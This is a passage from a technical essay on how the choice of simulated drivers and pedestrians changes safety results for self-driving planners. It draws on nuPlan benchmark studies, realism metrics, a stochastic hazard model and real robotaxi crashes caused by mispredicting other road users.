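Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s\* the gap it wants, a its maximum acceleration and k a fixed exponent. At the desired speed the first two terms cancel, so the car brakes at a · (s\*/s)². In nuPlan, an IDM car ignores vehicles in adjacent lanes, so an orange car driven by IDM would not react while the white car prepared to merge. If the white car then merged 10 metres ahead when the orange car wanted a gap of 30, and a was 1 m/s², the orange car would brake at 9 m/s², about as hard as a car can on a dry road. A planner can pass many merging tests by relying on other cars to brake this hard.

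Pedestrians and cyclists don't react even in nuPlan's reactive traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, explains that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model.

The newest way to simulate traffic is with a neural network trained to imitate recorded traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner in all three kinds of traffic. Even the choice between the two older kinds affects results. According to *CaRL* (2025), planners that learned by imitation score between 85 and 90 out of 100 in replayed traffic but have difficulty adapting to IDM traffic.

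### The same planners among different drivers

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 planners in nuPlan, first with IDM traffic and then with a learned traffic model called SMART. Every half second, SMART selects each car's next movement from 1,024 options. The researchers always used the most probable movement so that the simulation would be repeatable. The resulting traffic is more varied than IDM traffic, but a driver who would brake 60 per cent of the time brakes every time, so the planners are never tested against the less likely reaction.

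The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards progress, comfort and a safe distance. A scene scores zero if the planner causes a collision or leaves the road. In 1,090 mostly ordinary scenes, 12 of the 13 planners scored 2 to 8 points lower with SMART traffic. The other scored the same, and the planners' ranking hardly changed.

Dense lane changes had a much larger effect. DTPP, a planner that learns its predictions and its planning costs together, fell from 73 to 24 points, and from second place to ninth. CaRL, the best planner in the ordinary scenes with SMART traffic, fell from 66 to 29. A simple planner that follows the car ahead dropped only from 63 to 53, which moved it from fourth place to first. GameFormer, which uses game theory to model interactions, rose from 28 to 37. There were only ten of these scenes, so one scene could change a score by up to ten points. One scene can't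 explain the drops of DTPP and CaRL, but the smaller changes may mean little.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports collision rates as well as scores. It tested the same planner, Diffusion Planner, in five kinds of traffic on a set of difficult scenes. The collision rate was 1.5 per cent with replayed traffic, 2.3 per cent with IDM traffic, and 1.5 and 1.8 per cent with two learned models that react continuously. It was 8.9 per cent with a learned model that did not update its cars' movements frame by frame. Because only the other cars changed, they account for the sixfold difference between the lowest and highest rates. The smaller differences are less certain. If the percentages refer to scenes, and the set has about 280 of them, 1.5 and 1.8 per cent differ by about one collision.

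Both groups also scored several of the same planners on this difficult set, with rather different results:

| Planner | Hagedorn: IDM traffic | Hagedorn: SMART traffic | Peng: IDM traffic | Peng: learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid (partly learned) | 76 | 72 | 76 | 67 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
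| Replayed human drive | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |

The two groups' scores agree to within about a point with IDM traffic, but with learned traffic, PDM-Closed beats Diffusion Planner by 11 points in one study and loses to it by 9 in the other. An engineer choosing between these planners would pick a different one depending on which study they used. Both groups replaced IDM with traffic they consider more realistic, and each proposes its own as a new standard.

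The last row suggests a reason. A replayed human drive can't respond to anything, so it scores well only if the surrounding cars do roughly what they did in the recording. Peng and colleagues let their model control only the cars that interact most with the planner's car, and replay the rest. Their traffic may therefore stay closer to the recordings, which would favour planners trained to imitate such recordings.

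*SPACeR* (2025) compares planners' scores in replayed traffic with their scores among two kinds of learned driver models, and judges the models' realism partly by how they change the planners' rankings. A change in rankings shows that the choice of driver model matters, but deciding which ranking is right would require results from the road.

All these experiments change the drivers' behaviour without specifying what the drivers want. They support the general claim that a safety result can depend on the driver model, but they can't show how large an error in a reward function has to be to change that result.

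### Changing what the simulated drivers want

The benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* comes closer. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to drive with many different reward functions. In each training run, every simulated driver received a random set of ten reward weights, which the network took as an input. After training, the researchers fixed the weights to produce aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, and tested five planners among each kind in 1,000 highly interactive scenes. The table shows the planners' average scores out of 100.

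| Planner | Aggressive traffic | Normal traffic | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (follows the car ahead) | 20 | 19 | 12 |
| PDM (rule-based) | 34 | 30 | 17 |
| SMART (imitates recordings) | 35 | 33 | 21 |
| PPO (trained by reinforcement learning) | 58 | 54 | 44 |
| PDM and PPO combined | 64 | 61 | 48 |

Every planner did worst among cautious drivers. A scene scores zero if the planner fails to reach its goal, and hesitant drivers can block the way, so the lower scores needn't mean more collisions. Changing the drivers' preferences altered the scores a great deal here, but the planners ranked in the same order in all three columns.

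The collision rate did change sharply in another test. The PPO planner had learned by self-play, in which copies of the same network drive all the cars. It caused almost no collisions among its copies, but its collision rate was about ten times higher among IDM cars, and training for up to 100 billion steps did not eliminate the difference. Testing it only among its copies would therefore have been nearly circular, like checking the white car only against the response it planned for.

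The three driving styles are far apart, and the weights behind them did not come from human driving. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors as small as the thresholds in the 2019 simulations. But the network accepts any weights within its training range, so engineers could test small errors more directly by starting a merge among normal drivers, moving the weights towards the aggressive set in small steps, and recording where the first collision occurs. They would have to check that the change in preferences caused the collision, because the network's behaviour does not always follow from the weights it is given.

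### Realistic drivers and useful ones

If the result depends on the simulated drivers, the obvious remedy is to use the most realistic ones. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge ranks traffic models by realism. Each model generates 32 possible continuations of each recorded scene. The challenge uses the spread of speeds, distances between cars and other features across these continuations to estimate how probable the real one was. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026), the 2025 version also counts traffic-light violations.

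A sample of 32 continuations is small for studying rare reactions. If a driver has a 1 per cent chance of refusing to brake, there is about a 72 per cent chance that none of the 32 will include a refusal. A model that never produces one would get nearly the same score as a model that produces them at the right rate.

The benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues shows that simulated drivers can have nearly the same realism score and still give very different test results. On the challenge's 2024 scale, real traffic scored 0.80 in the interactive scenes and random movement 0.41. SMART scored 0.74, the aggressive drivers 0.67, the normal ones 0.68 and the cautious ones 0.65. Yet PDM scored twice as high among the aggressive drivers as among the cautious ones.

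Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, asked whether realistic driver models are also the useful ones for training a self-driving car. They fitted three rule-based models and three neural networks to recordings from German motorways, and added two models that accelerated and steered at random. They trained a driving policy among each kind of driver, then tested every policy among all eight, using separately fitted versions of the models.

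None of the usual realism measures reliably predicted which driver model was best to train with. Training with the same driver model used in the test was not always best either. When tested in IDM traffic, a policy trained in IDM traffic earned less reward than policies trained with five of the other models.

The driver models' own crash rates matter more for safety tests. One measure compares their speeds, accelerations and following distances with those of real drivers, and a lower value means a closer match. The closest match, at 0.03, was a simple neural network that crashed in 63 per cent of runs. One of the random drivers scored 0.05 and crashed in 91 per cent. IDM scored 0.31, apparently the worst of the eight, and crashed in 0.06 per cent. A planner surrounded by the neural-network drivers would be in many collisions it did nothing to cause. Jiang and colleagues vary behaviour and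 measure how useful the models are for training, so their study doesn't establish which model gives the most accurate safety test.

Simulated pedestrians raise the same problem. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports that, under the same test conditions, the CARLA simulator's standard pedestrian was hit in 23.3 per cent of runs and a new pedestrian model in 7.5 per cent. Even the lower figure is well above the rate in real traffic, so neither figure could serve as an estimate of how often cars hit pedestrians.

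### Measured reactions and assumed failure rates

The simulator study by Broaddus and colleagues varies the automated car's behaviour but does not test a planner. In one layout, neither side clearly had right of way, and the software matched the automated car's approach speed to the human's so that both arrived at about the same time. The human crossed first in 3 of 50 trials when the car never yielded, 30 of 50 when it responded to the human, and 36 of 49 when it always yielded.

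A driver model fitted to encounters with one of these cars could therefore be badly wrong about encounters with another. This matters whenever engineers change the planner, because people may respond differently to the new planner than they did in the old recordings. People weren't fully predictable even when the car always yielded. In 13 of the 49 trials the human let it go first, so a planner that assumed the human would always go first would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

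In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) vary probabilities instead. They model driving as a series of random moves between eight states, such as driving fast through an intersection while braking for a hazard. In a hazardous state, the perception system can overlook the hazard, or the driving policy can respond wrongly to a hazard that has been detected. Wrongly predicting that another driver will yield would be a failure of the second kind.

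With perfect perception, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours was well below 1 per cent at a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁶ and above 3 per cent at 10⁻⁵. Under a 1 per cent limit, the first car would pass and the second would fail, but the risk rises steadily between them, without the sudden jump seen at a near tie between two manoeuvres. When only perception could fail, with a probability of 10⁻³, the probability of an accident was about 0.1 per cent for serious accidents and 0.12 per cent for minor ones.

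Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the driving policy. Their comparison of policy with perception should be read with some caution, because they express perception failures as a probability per hazard and policy failures as a rate over time. Their model also includes no other drivers who choose how to respond. It shows that rare mistakes in responding to hazards can add up over thousands of hours, but it does not show how often a wrong driver model causes those mistakes.

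### Collisions after a wrong expectation

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars was preparing to turn right from El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. It had moved to the right-hand side of a wide lane, where sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. After letting some traffic pass, it began to move back towards the middle of the lane at less than 2 mph. It struck the side of a public bus that was coming up from behind at about 15 mph, but nobody was hurt.

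Google stated in its monthly report on the project that the car had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield, so the mistake was in predicting what the bus driver would do. The company accepted some responsibility because there would have been no collision if its car had stayed still. The test driver had seen the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow down or stop, so the same mistake can occur without a learned reward function.

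In June 2022, a car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company, was turning left across traffic in San Francisco. An oncoming car was approaching quickly in a right-turn lane. The Cruise car predicted that the other car would turn right and stopped in the intersection, but the other car went straight and hit it. Cruise later recalled the software in 80 vehicles and said in its recall report that the software could predict another vehicle's path incorrectly in such turns.

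A collision in Las Vegas in April 2025 involved the opposite mistake. A car approached the road from a driveway, and an empty robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, predicted that it would pull out. The robotaxi slowed and steered to the right, but the other car stopped, and the robotaxi hit it despite braking hard. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles because it could mispredict another car's movement. Always predicting that the other driver will go would not have prevented this collision, because the robotaxi had acted on that prediction.

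Other collisions can look similar but come from errors in predicting how an object will move. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise, the car had based its prediction on the front section of the bus, which it could no longer see, while the rear section was slowing in front of it. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, which a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. Waymo attributed this to a wrong prediction of how the towed truck would move. A better model of what drivers want would not have corrected either error.

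A collision in January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, is harder to classify. Waymo said that the child had come out suddenly from behind a tall SUV and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to below 6 mph before contact. The US road-safety regulator opened an investigation, partly into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. The car could not have predicted the choices of a child it couldn't see, but it could still have misjudged how likely a child was to be there.

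### What a single crash can show about verification

The Google collision is the closest of these to the lane change, but it does not establish that the car's driver model was wrong overall. Suppose buses yield in 99 per cent of such encounters and the model had learned this rate exactly. If the planner treated 99 per cent as certainty, a collision would still be likely eventually, and the fault would lie in how the planner used the prediction. To distinguish this from a wrong model, an investigator would need to know how many similar encounters ended without a collision, which a crash report does not include.

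A crash is also weak evidence about the error bound. If Google had published the model's scores for yielding and for driving on, we could calculate a minimum error as half the gap between them, but only by assuming that the bus driver chose the option he liked best. He may have driven on because he expected the car to stay where it was, in which case the model could have been right about his preferences.

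A crash also does not refute a proof if other drivers behaved differently from what the proof assumed, for example if a bus driver was assumed to yield but did not. A crash in which every assumption held would reveal a mistake in the proof or in the model of the cars.

After the 2016 collision, Google tested thousands of variations of the scene in simulation and changed its software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often. That change fits the evidence from one crash, but testing it in simulation also required a model of the bus driver, and how well the tests predicted the next encounter depended on that model.
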